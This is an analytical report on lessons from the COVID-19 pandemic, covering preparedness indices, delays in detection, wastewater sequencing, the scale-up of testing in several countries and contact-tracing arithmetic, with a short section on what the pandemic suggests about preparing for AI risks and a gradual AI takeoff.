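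The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues instead used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. They argue that those estimates depend more on reported COVID-19 deaths, and therefore on testing. But IHME has since lowered its own estimate, and the countries where modelling matters most tend to have low scores, so the result depends on which model is right for those countries. Some of the team also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

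Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of this problem by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. They too found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years. This suggests that the score partly measures whether a country is rich and well governed. Preparation may still have made a modest difference, which would be hard to detect in such small groups.

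The results for single categories support the same conclusion. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the risk environment had by far the strongest relationship with mortality (−0.59, compared with −0.25 for detection), and it was the only category whose relationship held with all three sets of excess deaths. Within that category, effective government and public confidence in government were both associated with lower mortality. The United States ranked first on the index but 30th of 57 high-income countries for risk environment, and it had the 41st-lowest mortality ratio.

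A briefing from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries, but had no meaningful relationship with it in islands. Some islands had kept the virus out by closing their borders.

The claim that preparation was useless is based on poor early data. But the better studies do not show that plans and laboratories saved many lives in countries that were already rich and well run. More capable states did cope better, but that kind of capability takes far longer to build than a stockpile.

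### Measuring preparedness for AI

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring countries' readiness for AI risks in a similar way. It sorts indicators into three groups: vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (what a country can use straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce risk over the longer term). For cyberattacks, a country's reliance on digital services is a sign of vulnerability, the speed at which organisations install software patches is part of coping capacity, and training future security specialists is part of adaptive capacity. The framework also covers chemical and biological attacks.

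In a trial on Australia, the team took some of its biological data from the Global Health Security Index. They found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use, and they had no agreed standard for judging whether Australia's performance was good enough. They call the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment. That modesty is justified, because it took a pandemic to test the health index and researchers still disagree about the result. No comparable event has yet tested the indicators for AI.

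Gandhi and colleagues suggest that an AI system with some ability to carry out cyberattacks might be a lower priority in a country with strong cyber resilience. This use of the framework needs particular care. The United States and Britain had the highest preparedness scores in 2019, so the same reasoning applied to infectious disease would have meant relaxing precautions there first. The framework does include general indicators of state capacity, such as impartial public services, and the pandemic studies suggest that these deserve a lot of weight.

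### Krakovna and Shah on gradual AI progress

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a May 2020 post by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argues that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world gradually. By the definition Krakovna uses, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People often expect this to be safer than a sudden change because society can learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered all three advantages and that most institutions failed to use them.

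Krakovna says that governments failed to apply the lessons of SARS to a virus with different properties, and Hallett's findings on Britain strongly support this. (Krakovna lists COVID-19's "higher virulence" as one of the differences, but SARS killed a far higher share of known patients, about 10%.) South Korea is a partial exception. MERS had spread through its hospitals in 2015, and in the comparison by Abbey and colleagues the country had the second-fewest COVID-19 cases per person and the fourth-fewest deaths. Some countries evidently do learn from experience, though perhaps mainly from their own disasters.

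She claims that Western countries had at least a month's warning from China and that most failed to use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. She also notes that people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. A timely response meant acting before there was consensus, which made the people who called for it look as if they were panicking. This part of her argument applies most readily to other threats, because it depends on how people judge early warnings and not on anything particular to viruses.

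The pandemic supports Krakovna's claim that gradual change is not safe by default. It gives less support to the idea that slow change might be hardly better than fast change. Governments that wasted the first months could still buy equipment, expand testing and give out vaccines later, and a sudden catastrophe might leave no such opportunity. Krakovna called her post fairly speculative.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the world had handled COVID-19 worse than it could have, but gave three reasons why AI might go better:

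- The pandemic posed many novel problems, and he did not expect that with AI.
- There would be more time to make decisions about AI.
- People can prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, from ever arising, whereas preventing pandemics is "not really an option".

Krakovna disputed the first point, replying that the shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict, and asked for other examples of novel problems. Shah mentioned fears about the food supply and the difficulty of deciding what America's first long stay-at-home orders should cover. Hallett's evidence partly supports both of them, since governments could have foreseen the shortages but had barely thought about lockdowns. It is harder to see why AI should bring fewer surprises, since "AI psychosis" has already been one.

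She did not answer Shah's best point, which is about time. COVID-19 cases could double every few days, while AI developers and governments may have years. But time helps only if people use it. Britain had 17 years after SARS to write a plan for a coronavirus pandemic, and more than six after Walport's letter to the prime minister. Shah's point is also about AI development as a whole, but a single AI-assisted attack could still spread within hours.

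Krakovna answered that societies can help prevent pandemics by making laboratories safer and reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses. Shah accepted that these measures lower the risk but said they cannot remove it. He repeated that alignment work, which aims to stop misalignment from arising, should be compared with efforts to stop pandemics from starting. It was unclear to him that those efforts had been inadequate before COVID-19. The distinction is sound for misalignment, which developers may be able to correct before they release a system, but weaker for misuse, where many people can cause harm with the same tool. Even if Shah is right, his argument supports prevention rather than a resilience-first strategy.

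In a note added to the discussion after the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna said she believed governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice. She had this hope even though Britain had delayed its lockdown against Alpha because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. She offered no measurements, and the travel bans she cited show that a fast reaction is not always useful. She also limited her hope to warning signs similar to those institutions have met before. Governments had been fighting COVID-19 for nearly two years when Omicron appeared, so their faster reaction to it is little evidence of how they would handle a threat with properties they had never seen.

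## Detection: how long the outbreak went unnoticed and unbelieved

Measuring how long COVID-19 went unnoticed requires separating four events: someone first caught the virus, a doctor suspected something unusual, scientists published the cause, and governments accepted that it was dangerous. The last has no single date because governments did so at different times. The usual markers are WHO's emergency declaration and its later use of the word "pandemic".

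| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| First human infection | About 18 November 2019 | n/a |
| Wuhan doctors send off a sample from an unexplained pneumonia | 24 December 2019 | 36 |
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 18 |
| WHO declares an international emergency | 30 January 2020 | 19 |
| WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 11 March 2020 | 41 |

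The first date is an estimate and could be wrong by several weeks. The others come from *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. WHO set up the panel at its member states' request, and Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, led it.

### Dating the first infection

Viruses make occasional errors when they copy themselves, and in SARS-CoV-2 these mutations build up at a fairly steady rate. Researchers can use them as a clock. Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, estimate a rate that works out at about 24 mutations a year over the whole genome, or one every 15 days. Suppose two genomes collected on the same day differ by d mutations, and each line of descent gains μ mutations a year. Their most recent common ancestor existed

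t = d / 2μ

years earlier. The 2 is there because both lines have been changing. With μ at 24, a difference of four mutations means a common ancestor about a month ago. In practice, researchers fit a family tree to hundreds of genomes at once and get a range of dates.

Pekar and colleagues dated the common ancestor of 583 virus genomes collected in China to 9 December 2019, with a range of 17 November to 20 December. The first person probably caught the virus earlier than that ancestor's date. Doctors had traced one patient's illness to 1 December, and newspapers had reported Chinese government records of a case on 17 November. Some early lineages probably died out before anyone sampled them. If the first patient infects two people and one of them infects nobody, all later infections descend from the other, and the common ancestor is more recent than the first infection.

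To estimate how long before the common ancestor the first infection occurred, the team simulated 1,000 outbreaks, each growing from one person to 1,000 infections. The median gap was 8 days, but some were as long as six weeks. The team then kept only the results that fitted the earliest known patient, so the estimate depends on which patient that was. If the case of 17 November is genuine, the first infection happened around 4 November and probably no earlier than 15 October. If the earliest real case is the one from 1 December, the estimate moves to 17 November.

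In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022) started instead from the earliest patient they considered unambiguous, a seafood seller who fell ill on 10 December. They dated the first human infection to about 18 November, with a range of 23 October to 8 December. They also argued that the virus jumped from animals to people at least twice, but the date does not seem to depend on this, since the 2021 study assumed a single jump and reached similar dates.

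Other methods give similar dates. Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021), in *Dating first cases of COVID-19*, used reported cases instead of genomes and estimated that the first case occurred on 17 November, though possibly as early as 4 October. *An Evolutionary Portrait of the Progenitor SARS-CoV-2 and Its Dominant Offshoots*, a different genetic analysis, gives late October to mid-November. Genetic dates may be too early, because a virus may mutate unusually fast just after it reaches humans. In *Non-Molecular-Clock-Like Evolution following Viral Origins in Homo sapiens*, a simulation of the 2002 SARS virus, assuming a steady mutation rate put the first infection about 45 days too early. The error cannot be that large for COVID-19, because Wuhan's hospitals had patients by mid-December, but a smaller error would shorten the first gap.

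Nobody could realistically have noticed the outbreak in November. In the 2021 simulations, about four people had caught the virus by 17 November and nine by 1 December, and hospital admissions did not rise until mid or late December. A system that relies on sick people seeing doctors could not have detected the outbreak for most of the first 36 days.

### From the first alerts to the genome

Doctors acted quickly once patients appeared. The Independent Panel praises the Wuhan clinicians who noticed a cluster of odd pneumonias and sent samples for sequencing. The US Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology compiled from public reports in 2020, cites the Chinese news organisation Caixin on the results. Several commercial laboratories told the hospitals that the samples pointed to a new coronavirus, and one of them, BGI Genomics, had sequenced its genome by 26 December.

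On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases linked to the Huanan seafood market. People leaked them online within minutes. That day Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, shared a laboratory report with the word "SARS" circled in red, and her colleague Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, passed it on to former classmates. By the end of 31 December, WHO had heard of the outbreak from three sources. Taiwan's disease control agency had written to ask about it, a machine-translated news story had appeared on ProMED, a website that collects outbreak reports, and WHO's office in China had seen the city's public bulletin.

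The system for picking up news therefore worked in about a day. Chinese institutions slowed identification by withholding what they knew. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had nearly the whole genome on 2 January. China's national disease control centre had it on 3 January according to an article by its own experts, or 7 January according to the government's timeline. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai finished its sequence on 5 January. The sequence became public on 11 January, when Zhang's team posted it on an open website and official laboratories followed. That was 16 days after BGI's sequence, long enough for infections to grow about 15-fold at the 4.1-day doubling time in the 2021 simulations.

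Police reprimanded Li on 3 January for spreading "false" statements. He caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33. A reprimand like this discourages other doctors from reporting anything strange, though nobody can measure how many warnings this one prevented.

Confirming that the virus spread between people took even longer. In late December doctors scanned the lungs of a couple and their son and found the same pattern in all three, though only the mother had been to the market. The Independent Panel concludes that spread between people already looked likely by the end of December. Chinese experts confirmed it on national television on 20 January.

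The focus on the market may have contributed to the delay. Two studies of early confirmed cases linked 55–66% of them to the market. *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter* reports that a later search of medical records found 174 people who had fallen ill in December, only 32% of whom had a known link to the market. Investigators who looked first for patients with a market connection would have missed many who had caught the virus from another person.

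China defends its response as much faster than in 2002, when it took more than two months to report SARS. According to its official timeline, it regularly informed WHO from 3 January. It also let WHO staff visit Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. Part of the dispute is whether China answered WHO in time. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alerts, give a country 24 hours to answer a request for verification. WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, said the request went out on 1 January, which would make China's reply on 3 January late. The Independent Panel dates the formal request to 3 January, which would make the reply prompt. The treaty also requires countries to report such events without being asked, and the Congressional Research Service finds that China may not have done so. The comparison with SARS is fair, but it sets a low standard, because by then China's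 laboratories could identify a new virus within days.

### From the genome to acceptance

WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, so WHO did not declare one until a week later. An event qualifies for assessment as a potential emergency if it meets two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January.

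The panel also criticises WHO's advice on transmission. Channels Television's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) reports that on 21 January WHO called it "very clear" that at least some human-to-human spread was occurring. Before that, WHO had said only that such spread was possible. The panel argues that WHO should tell governments to assume a new respiratory pathogen spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise.

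WHO argues that the rules it had to follow led it to base its advice on the balance of existing evidence. It had also told health workers early on how to protect themselves. The panel accepts much of this and puts much of the blame on the regulations, which it says constrain rapid action.

A rule of assuming the worst would produce false alarms, but perhaps not many. In the 2021 study by Pekar and colleagues, about 70% of simulated outbreaks died out, typically after a single infection, and none of those exceeded 44 infections. Doctors would rarely notice outbreaks that small. If a virus spreads between people at all, a cluster that has put dozens of them in hospital is therefore unlikely to die out. Every patient might instead have caught the virus separately from an animal, and in such cases the rule would sometimes be wrong. But a false alarm would lead only to some weeks of unnecessary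 precautions, so the panel's argument is convincing.

Declaring the emergency a week earlier might have changed little by itself, because most governments did not respond forcefully when it was declared. WHO's committee said at the time that countries could still interrupt the spread by finding cases early, isolating them and tracing contacts. Many governments took no concerted action until March, when hospitals were filling up or the virus was visibly spreading. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when countries had reported 118,000 cases. The word has no meaning in the regulations, but WHO used it partly because it was alarmed by how little governments were doing.

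According to the panel, February 2020 was "a lost month" because governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Some leaders also worried about alarming the public. President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked playing the virus down because he did not want to create a panic.

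### Undetected spread in the United States and Europe

Low case counts made waiting easier to defend, but they were low largely because of how health services looked for cases. Most countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to China. The United States tested those travellers and close contacts of known patients until 27 February. Someone who caught the virus in Seattle from a traveller whom nobody had diagnosed did not qualify for a test, so the rules could hardly have revealed local spread. (Tests were also in short supply.)

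Systems that track symptoms also missed the early outbreak, because the virus arrived during influenza season. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, finds that none of the systems covering areas such as Seattle showed anything unusual. When Santa Clara County in California tested patients with respiratory symptoms at four urgent care clinics between 5 and 14 March, about 8% had COVID-19.

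In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021) simulated how travellers carried the virus around the world, and adjusted the model to match the cases that other countries had found in people arriving from China. They conclude that at least 10 people a day were probably catching the virus locally in California by the week of 19 January; in Italy, Britain, Germany and France around the end of January; and in New York by early February. They estimate that by 8 March, surveillance had found about 9 in every 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 in every 1,000 in Europe.

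Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, used deaths to estimate how many people had been infected. By 12 March the country had reported 39 deaths from locally acquired infections. The team simulated chains of infection from known imported cases and fitted the simulations to that death count. Their central estimate was about 109,000 local infections, compared with 1,514 reported local cases. For about a month, health services had detected fewer than 10% of the local infections that caused symptoms.

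The table gives these results as infections per detected case and adds two others. The figure for China comes from a simulation cited in *Evaluation of undetected cases during the COVID-19 epidemic in Austria*, and the one for England comes from *The local burden of disease during the first wave*.

| Place and period | Method | Infections per detected case | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 10–23 January | Simulation | About 7 | Not given |
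| United States, to 8 March | Travel model | About 110 | 29–1,000 |
| Europe, to 8 March | Travel model | About 29 | 11–250 |
| United States, to 12 March | Model fitted to deaths | About 72 | Below 1 to 9,400 |
| England, whole first wave | Infection survey | About 6 | 4.5–7.5 |

The second American range is wide because 39 deaths are too few for a precise estimate, and because a small change in the assumed reproduction number greatly changes the result. Its lower end is impossible because it is below the number of detected cases. Still, 82.5% of the simulations had more than 10,000 infections, and the two American estimates are close despite using different data.

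There is less physical evidence for early spread. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* reports genetic material from the virus in patient samples from late January, more than a month before the state's first reported case. The researchers had no complete genomes, so they could not tell whether those infections led to the outbreak in March or died out.

Local officials could have inferred from very few reported cases that an epidemic was probably already under way. Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023) calculate in *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US* that an American county with one reported case by 16 March 2020 had, on average, a 71% chance of already having an undetected epidemic.

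### What would detect a new pathogen sooner

Infected people shed many viruses into sewage whether or not they see a doctor, so health agencies can test wastewater. For known viruses, this often gives a short warning before diagnoses rise. In Marseille, SARS-CoV-2 rose in sewage five days before diagnoses did and influenza nine to ten days before, but respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections, rose only after diagnoses did (*Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus*). The American national system sequenced more than 86,000 wastewater samples in 2023 and 2024 (*Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*). Even for known viruses, samples often contain too little viral material to sequence well. Colorado found a new influenza subgroup on 16 October 2025, but only 17% of the 649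 samples it sequenced that season were good enough to show which subgroups were present (*Early-Season Detection of Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K in Wastewater, Colorado, USA, 2025–2026*).

Tests like these find only what they are designed to find. To catch an unknown virus, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample, a method called untargeted or metagenomic sequencing. Nearly all of that material comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sewage data from earlier studies with local infection rates. When 1% of a population caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, the virus made up from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 2.6 billion of the sequenced fragments, depending on the study.

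They then estimated what one site would have to spend each year to collect 100 fragments of a similar virus before a given share of the local population had caught it:

| Share infected at detection | Untargeted sequencing | With enrichment for known respiratory viruses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $69,100 to $101,000 |
| 0.01% | $1.98 million to over $1 billion | $69,100 to $287,000 |

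Enrichment uses chemical probes to pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses. It is far cheaper but may miss a virus that resembles none of them.

In Wuhan, a city of 11 million, 0.01% of the population is about 1,100 people, roughly the number who had caught the virus by the start of 2020. A system that could detect the virus at that level, costing at least $2 million a year per site, would therefore have raised the alarm at about the same time as the city's doctors did. One that needed 1% of the population to be infected would have taken almost four weeks longer at the early rate of growth. Untargeted sequencing would probably add more where clinicians are less alert, or when a disease causes few symptoms at first. Ordinary wastewater tests could have helped in Europe and the United States in February 2020, since laboratories already had the genome and mainly needed to learn where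 the virus was.

Coverage in 2026 is small but growing. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, the American network that produced the largest public dataset. Between December 2023 and December 2025, the network sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, serving 13 million people, or about 4% of Americans. Its readings follow clinical trends for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus, which is good evidence that the method works for viruses already in wide circulation. Each sample yields about a billion pairs of fragments. Grimm and colleagues estimate that one such sample a week would be roughly enough to catch a new SARS-CoV-2-like virus at 1% under favourable conditions, but far too little at 0.01%. In March 2026, SecureBio, one of the organisations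 behind CASPER, noted that the network had produced most of the wastewater metagenomic data in the main public archive, which suggests that most of the world has very little of this kind of surveillance.

More sensitive instruments would shorten the time before the first alert, but the longer delay came after it. Doctors found the new disease about five weeks after the first infection, when probably only a few hundred people had caught it. Many governments then waited through the two months between the genome's publication and 11 March, although the evidence was public. Better sequencing would not obviously shorten that second delay, because a government that could discount hospital wards full of pneumonia patients would find it even easier to discount an unfamiliar sequence in sewage with no known patients.

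## Testing and tracing: from a working test to mass capacity

Laboratories could test for COVID-19 almost as soon as they had the virus's genome. By 13 January 2020, two days after the sequence became public, WHO had published a test protocol from a team at the Charité hospital in Berlin. But in March, most people in Britain and the United States with a cough and fever could not get a test. What happened in those two months matters for the scaling premise, that countermeasures reach the needed scale before the harm occurs.

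### How a PCR test works and what limits capacity

The standard test uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to detect:

1. A health worker swabs the patient's nose or throat, and a laboratory extracts the genetic material.
2. An enzyme converts the virus's RNA into DNA, because PCR copies only DNA.
3. A machine heats and cools the sample about 40 times. Primers, short pieces of DNA made to match the virus, attach to the chosen stretch if it is there, and each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies.
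4. A chemical probe glows as the copies build up, and enough light counts as a positive result.

Ten copies become about 10 billion after 30 cycles (10 × 2^30). The method is therefore very sensitive, but it also amplifies any contamination. Laboratories check for contamination by running a negative control, a sample known to contain no virus, alongside the patients' samples. If the control glows, they cannot trust a positive result from that batch.

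A laboratory can run only as many tests a day as its scarcest input allows. One with machines for 2,000 samples a day, staff for 1,500 and extraction chemicals for 600 can test only 600 people, and buying more machines would not raise that number. In the spring of 2020, laboratories around the world ran short of extraction chemicals and swabs at the same time (one of the main swab makers, Copan, is in Lombardy, the centre of Italy's first outbreak). A laboratory also needs a regulator's approval before it can test anyone. Slow data links can waste completed tests by delaying results to patients and contact tracers.

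### The United States: faulty kits and excluded laboratories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test in January. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised it on 4 February, and the CDC began sending kits to state and local public health laboratories that week. Within days, many of them reported positive signals from their negative controls, which contain no virus.

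The kit tested for three stretches of the genome. CDC scientists later found two faults, which Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) describe in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time RT-PCR diagnostic panel*. Synthetic viral material had contaminated one component. In another, the primers and probe could react with each other and glow even when no virus was present. On 26 February the CDC told laboratories to leave out the component causing most of the problems if the rest of their kit worked. For nearly three weeks before that, most public health laboratories had to send their samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

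A faulty first batch would have mattered less if other laboratories had been able to step in. American hospital and university laboratories can normally use their own tests without asking the FDA. The government's emergency declaration was meant to speed up the response, but under FDA policy it meant that these laboratories needed an emergency authorisation first. Alexander Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed his laboratory's application and learned that he also had to send a copy by post. In late February, researchers running an influenza study in Seattle tested their stored swabs for the new virus without approval. They found it in a teenager who had not travelled, but officials later told them to stop testing.

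On 29 February the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use their own tests once they had checked them, and apply for authorization afterwards. The agency had some reason for its earlier caution. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without reviewing them first, and later had to remove many poor ones from the market. But a university laboratory that checks its own PCR test poses a much smaller risk than an unknown manufacturer selling a kit nationwide, and the earlier rules did not account for that difference.

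The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort based at *The Atlantic*, compiled the states' test counts. The daily numbers here are rounded:

| Date | American tests |
|---|---|
| End of February 2020 | The CDC had tested fewer than 500 people in total |
| 16 March 2020 | About 10,000 a day |
| 27 March 2020 | About 100,000 a day |
| Mid-April 2020 | About 150,000 a day |
| Late July 2020 | About 800,000 a day |
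| Mid-January 2021 | About 2 million a day |

In the second half of March, testing doubled in less than four days, about as fast as the virus was spreading. Some of that rise came from better reporting, but much came from commercial and hospital laboratories that already had the machines and staff. Supply shortages then slowed the growth, and the next twentyfold increase took more than nine months.

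The rise in testing in March came too late to contain the virus. By 12 March the states had reported only about 10,000 tests, while Perkins and colleagues estimate that there had been roughly 109,000 local infections. Even if every test had gone to a different infected person, testing would have found fewer than one in ten of them.

### South Korea: what MERS had changed

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case around 20 January. On 27 January, when South Korea had four cases, its disease control agency called representatives of about 20 diagnostics companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. Officials asked them to develop tests at once and promised rapid approval. The first company received approval on 4 February, the day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit, and a second followed eight days later. South Korean regulators approved these tests on less evidence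 than usual and had experts compare results across laboratories as the tests came into use.

By the middle of March, South Korea had tested more than 250,000 people. The United States, with over six times the population, had tested well under 100,000. Daily new cases in South Korea's first wave peaked at 909 on 29 February. Two weeks later, the country was finding about 100 a day, without having ordered people to stay at home.

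South Korea could do this because of changes it made after a MERS outbreak in 2015. One returning traveller set off the outbreak, which infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. At first only government laboratories could confirm a case, and the government kept the names of affected hospitals secret while patients moved between them. Afterwards the authorities created a procedure for approving unlicensed tests in an emergency and gave contact tracers more access to phone location data and card payment records. They had fixed a general weakness, the dependence on a few government laboratories, so the fix also worked for COVID-19 without their having to predict a new coronavirus.

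Other factors besides testing helped shrink the outbreak. More than half of the early cases were linked to one religious group, the Shincheonji Church of Jesus, and officials obtained its membership list, so they knew unusually well whom to test. Schools also stayed closed, and many people avoided going out. But South Korea's success still depended on testing, because tracers needed test results to know whose contacts to trace.

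### Britain: a test in January and a system in the summer

Britain had a good test, and its regulator was not the main obstacle. Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, developed the test from the virus's genome within three or four days, a witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In the Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), Hallett finds that Britain had no widespread testing, tracing or isolation for several months and that the virus spread "virtually unchecked", according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. Early efforts to contain it were "doomed to fail" because the system could handle only a small number of cases. In February, PHE had told the government's scientific advisers that it could cope with five new cases a week, or perhaps 50 if it expanded.

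In March the government stopped testing and tracing in the community. Hallett attributes this to a lack of tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. The witness who praised PHE's science instead emphasises PHE's advice. By this account, PHE said that Britain should not try to test or trace at scale, and that doing either outside hospitals was pointless once the virus was spreading in the community, because practically everyone would catch it. The witness had received that advice and is not a neutral judge of it. But the two explanations are compatible. The influenza plan had no place for mass testing, so officials did not expect to need the capacity and had not built it, which left them little choice by March.

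The government left some available capacity unused. Hallett finds that officials did not know what existing public and private laboratories could do, and failed to work with them or with local authorities, which had experience of tracing. The Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, had suitable machines and skilled staff who were about to be sent home. A witness from the institute told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Crick could offer limited local testing very quickly, whereas the large new "Lighthouse" laboratories the government was planning would take many months to work properly. Each Lighthouse laboratory took one to two months just to open.

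The British government had reasons to prefer large laboratories. Dozens of small ones would have needed common standards, deliveries and data links, and they could hardly have processed hundreds of thousands of samples a day. But small laboratories could have done the testing in the weeks before the large ones opened, when cases were still few enough for a few thousand tests to matter. Germany relied on its many existing laboratories and was running about 50,000 tests a day by the end of March, when Britain was running about 10,000.

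On 5 May, almost 16 weeks after PHE had its test, Boris Johnson asked Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive, to lead a taskforce on testing and tracing, as she confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. By then the government had announced 122,000 tests for 30 April, beating its target of 100,000, but about a third of those tests were kits it had sent out that laboratories had not yet processed.

Even unusually fast construction was slow compared with the virus. In December 2020, builders began work on the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory, a very large testing centre in the English Midlands. It processed its first samples about six months later, in June 2021. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, such a laboratory usually takes two to three years. The laboratory helped during the Omicron wave, but Britain's two deadliest waves had passed before it opened.

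Hallett contrasts Britain with Singapore, Australia and Germany, which were better prepared and had much lower death rates in the first six months. The comparison only weakly supports her case because the countries also differed in other ways, such as how early they restricted travel.

### The arithmetic of contact tracing

A test does not slow an epidemic unless people change what they do because of it. Contact tracing aims to reach the people whom a patient may have infected before they infect anyone else. How well that works depends on three shares: the share d of infected people whom health services detect, the share c of the people they infected whom tracers reach, and the share e of those contacts' onward transmission that quarantine prevents. Starting from a reproduction number of 3,

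Rt = 3 × (1 − d × c × e)

Rt falls below 1 only if d × c × e exceeds two-thirds. If each share is 80%, the product is 51% and Rt is still about 1.5. If the three shares are equal, each has to be about 88%.

The speed of quarantine determines e. Suppose that people infect others evenly between day 3 and day 7 after catching the virus, and that symptoms begin on day 5. On average, a contact catches the virus on the day the patient falls ill and starts infecting others three days later. Quarantining the contact within those three days prevents all of the contact's onward transmission, and each further day of delay allows a quarter of it to occur. The table shows the share of infected contacts that tracers must reach to bring Rt below 1.

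| Time from patient's first symptoms to contact's quarantine | Rt starts at 3, all cases detected | Rt starts at 3, 80% of cases detected | Rt starts at 1.5, 80% of cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days or less | 67% | 83% | 42% |
| 4 days | 89% | Impossible | 56% |
| 5 days | Impossible | Impossible | 83% |

In those three days, the patient has to notice symptoms, get a test, receive the result and name their contacts, and a tracer has to find those contacts. If the laboratory takes two days to return the result, only one day is left for the other steps.

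The calculation leaves out the benefit of patients isolating themselves, and it assumes that every contact follows instructions. A more detailed simulation gives similar thresholds. *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) found that tracers had to reach more than 70% of contacts to control most outbreaks with a reproduction number of 2.5, and more than 90% at 3.5. At 1.5, reaching fewer than half of contacts was enough. Tracing is therefore much more useful when other precautions have already slowed the spread.

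England's contact tracing fell far short of what it would have needed to control the virus alone. By early November 2020, tracers had reached about two-thirds of the contacts patients had named, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020). If health services were detecting half of all infections, probably an overestimate for that autumn, tracing would have lowered an Rt of 3 only to about 2, even if every contact reached had quarantined immediately and fully.

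### The NHS app and support for isolation

An app can save time because it can warn contacts as soon as a patient enters a positive result. It can also reach strangers the patient could not name. The government's first version failed a trial on the Isle of Wight in spring 2020, largely because it could not reliably detect iPhones. The replacement, released in England and Wales that September, used a Bluetooth system built by Apple and Google.

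In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied the app's first three months. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of those warned went on to test positive, a rate similar to that among contacts found by human tracers. The team estimated that the app prevented 284,000 cases by modelling how many warned people were infected and stayed at home, and 594,000 by comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of use. The second estimate is less certain because people who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways, but even the lower one is a large benefit for a cheap tool.

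The app also had drawbacks. It was hard to use for people without a suitable phone or the skills to operate it, as Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports. During the "pingdemic" of summer 2021, about 4.5 million people in Britain were isolating in a single week, partly because of the app, and Hallett finds that their absence from work directly affected the economy. If about 6% of warned contacts are infected, around 16 uninfected people stay at home for each infected one. Testing contacts each morning avoids most of this unnecessary isolation, and Britain later moved towards that approach with rapid tests that need no laboratory.

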